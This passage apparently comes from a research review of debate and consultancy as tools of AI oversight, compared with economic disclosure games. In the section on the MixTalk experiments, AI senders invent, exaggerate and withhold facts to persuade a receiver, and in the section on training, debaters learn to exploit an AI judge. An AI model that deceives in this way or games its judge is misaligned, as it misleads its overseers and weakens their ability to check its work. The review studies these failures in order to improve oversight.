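Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of judges' mistakes in consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. They explain that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge can't easily tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. The same difficulty arises in Dye's model, where an honest sender may have no evidence to show. In 14% of the mistakes, the judge was too trusting and accepted the wrong answer although the consultant had offered no plausible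 evidence for it.

People can also be too suspicious. In Michael and colleagues' study, with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges could clearly recognize a badly told lie but never fully stopped doubting an honest consultant.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which each sender knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Every sender could prove the number at no cost, so neither a lack of proof nor its cost could explain silence, and unravelling should have revealed every number. Senders did reveal high numbers, but they often withheld low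 ones, and receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent.

For example, suppose the numbers run from 1 to 5 with equal probability, and receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then gain by hiding their number. The average hidden number is 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high. Unravelling stops there unless receivers learn to lower their guess.

A verifier avoids this mistake because its response to silence is fixed. An opponent can protect a human judge from it by quoting a damaging passage that a debater leaves out, whereas a judge who hears only a consultant has to work out that the passage exists. Khan and colleagues also told debaters to point out when the other side offered no direct quotations, so an opponent could raise the suspicion for the judge.

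The judge still has to interpret the opponent's own silence, which is risky when opponents miss things. In two studies, a judge who treated every unanswered claim as proven would often have been wrong. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates, and Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of the mistakes in their study.

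### AI agents with a limited number of checks

In newer experiments, AI models play both sender and receiver. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents a game called MixTalk, in which the sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver must estimate 12 or 24 attributes. Tools can check half of the attributes, but the receiver can make only two to eight checks, depending on the version of the game, and some tools are unreliable. The sender can claim any value for any attribute, leave attributes out, and add a short persuasive statement. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing for persuasion.

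Mahmud and colleagues tested the effect of checking by having Grok 4.1 Fast send messages to GPT-5 mini under three sets of rules:

- **No checks.** The sender invented and exaggerated far more.
- **The original game.** The receiver could check a few claims, and its estimates were more accurate than with no checks.
- **Full disclosure.** The receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned. The sender mostly stopped inventing values and left out unfavourable attributes instead, and the receiver's estimates were the most accurate of the three.

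Unlike the quotation experiments, this comparison varies the amount of checking. But it involves only one pair of models, and the version with no checks also removed the cost of making claims, which the other versions kept. In the full-disclosure version, the sender lied less and hid more, much as disclosure theory would predict.

It is less clear whether receivers were suspicious enough. Mahmud and colleagues measure a receiver's pessimism by how far its estimates of omitted attributes fall below the average it should expect beforehand. In the games with 24 attributes, senders left out at least half of what mattered to their payoff. As receivers in those games, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0, so on balance they treated omitted attributes as about average. In the smaller games, all five models were slightly pessimistic, scoring from 0.03 to 0.10.

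Full unravelling would push these estimates to the lowest possible values, which would be too pessimistic here because senders paid for every claim and so had an innocent reason to leave some out. For some attributes, a sender also did best when the receiver's estimate was accurate, so its silence was no sign of bad news. Receivers did punish extreme silence. Gemini 3 Flash left out more than any other sender, and Mahmud and colleagues report that its omissions made receivers more pessimistic and its messages less persuasive.

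### When the judge already has the facts

In the story debates, the judge lacks facts, as an employer does. In other experiments, she has all the facts but the debaters are better at working out what follows from them, so her position is closer to a verifier's. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of experiment with AI judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. On reading tasks where the article was hidden from them, they were also more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. When nothing was hidden, debate was not consistently better than answering alone.

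Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a possible explanation. One model proposes an answer to a coding problem or a logic puzzle, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but not the experimenters' automatic scoring of the answers, and no tool marks any statement as true.

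A good criticism in this setting can be a witness in the sense of complexity theory. For example, a critic might give an input on which the proposed program fails. The judge can trace what the program does with that input and doesn't have to trust the critic.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In three of them, adding the critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference; judges checked much less after it had spoken and treated its criticism as testimony. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

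These failures do not arise in the economic models, where hard evidence needs no checking. If a verifier doesn't run V(x, w), the witness is only cheap talk. This reading of the result is an inference, since Elasky and colleagues do not discuss disclosure games.

An opponent can help even when no statement comes with a guarantee. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and each side got three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

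Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Having an opponent therefore helped even without a quotation tool, perhaps because judges could test the arguments against what they already knew. Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is far below the 84% and 88% in the story debates, although the questions and judges differed too much to attribute that gap to checked quotations.

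AI judges had more mixed results. In one version of the test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop could be due to chance.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, remove the opponent and let a verifier question a single prover. Their theory allows for a person who makes mistakes while checking. More checks then make her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. For example, if she wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers, she will reject a true claim that must pass ten checks about 40% of the time.

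They also ran simulations in which an AI model played the verifier. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover deliberately defended. However, the answers it accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Training models to debate

The theory assumes debaters who play well, but most of these experiments use models with no training in debate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both players in prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. They used questions from the same collection of reading problems as the story debates. Both players started as copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, and larger AI models replaced the human who settles the final subclaim.

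After up to 100 rounds of training, neither player had clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's strategy barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not improve steadily either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50%.

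Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn by gradual adjustment, and argue that it isn't only a matter of scale. Their experiment can't settle this because, as they acknowledge, they used small models and shallow debates and did not test hidden flaws, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The final check was also unreliable. The quotation tool gives the same answer every time, but here other models voted on each final subclaim, and the resulting rewards were only weakly related to whether the prover was right.

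Other attempts at training have gone better. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit an AI judge less than models trained on its feedback in the ordinary way. That paper lists tasks without automatic scoring as a direction for future work. Judges most need help with such tasks, but experimenters will also find it hardest to tell whether the judge was right on them.
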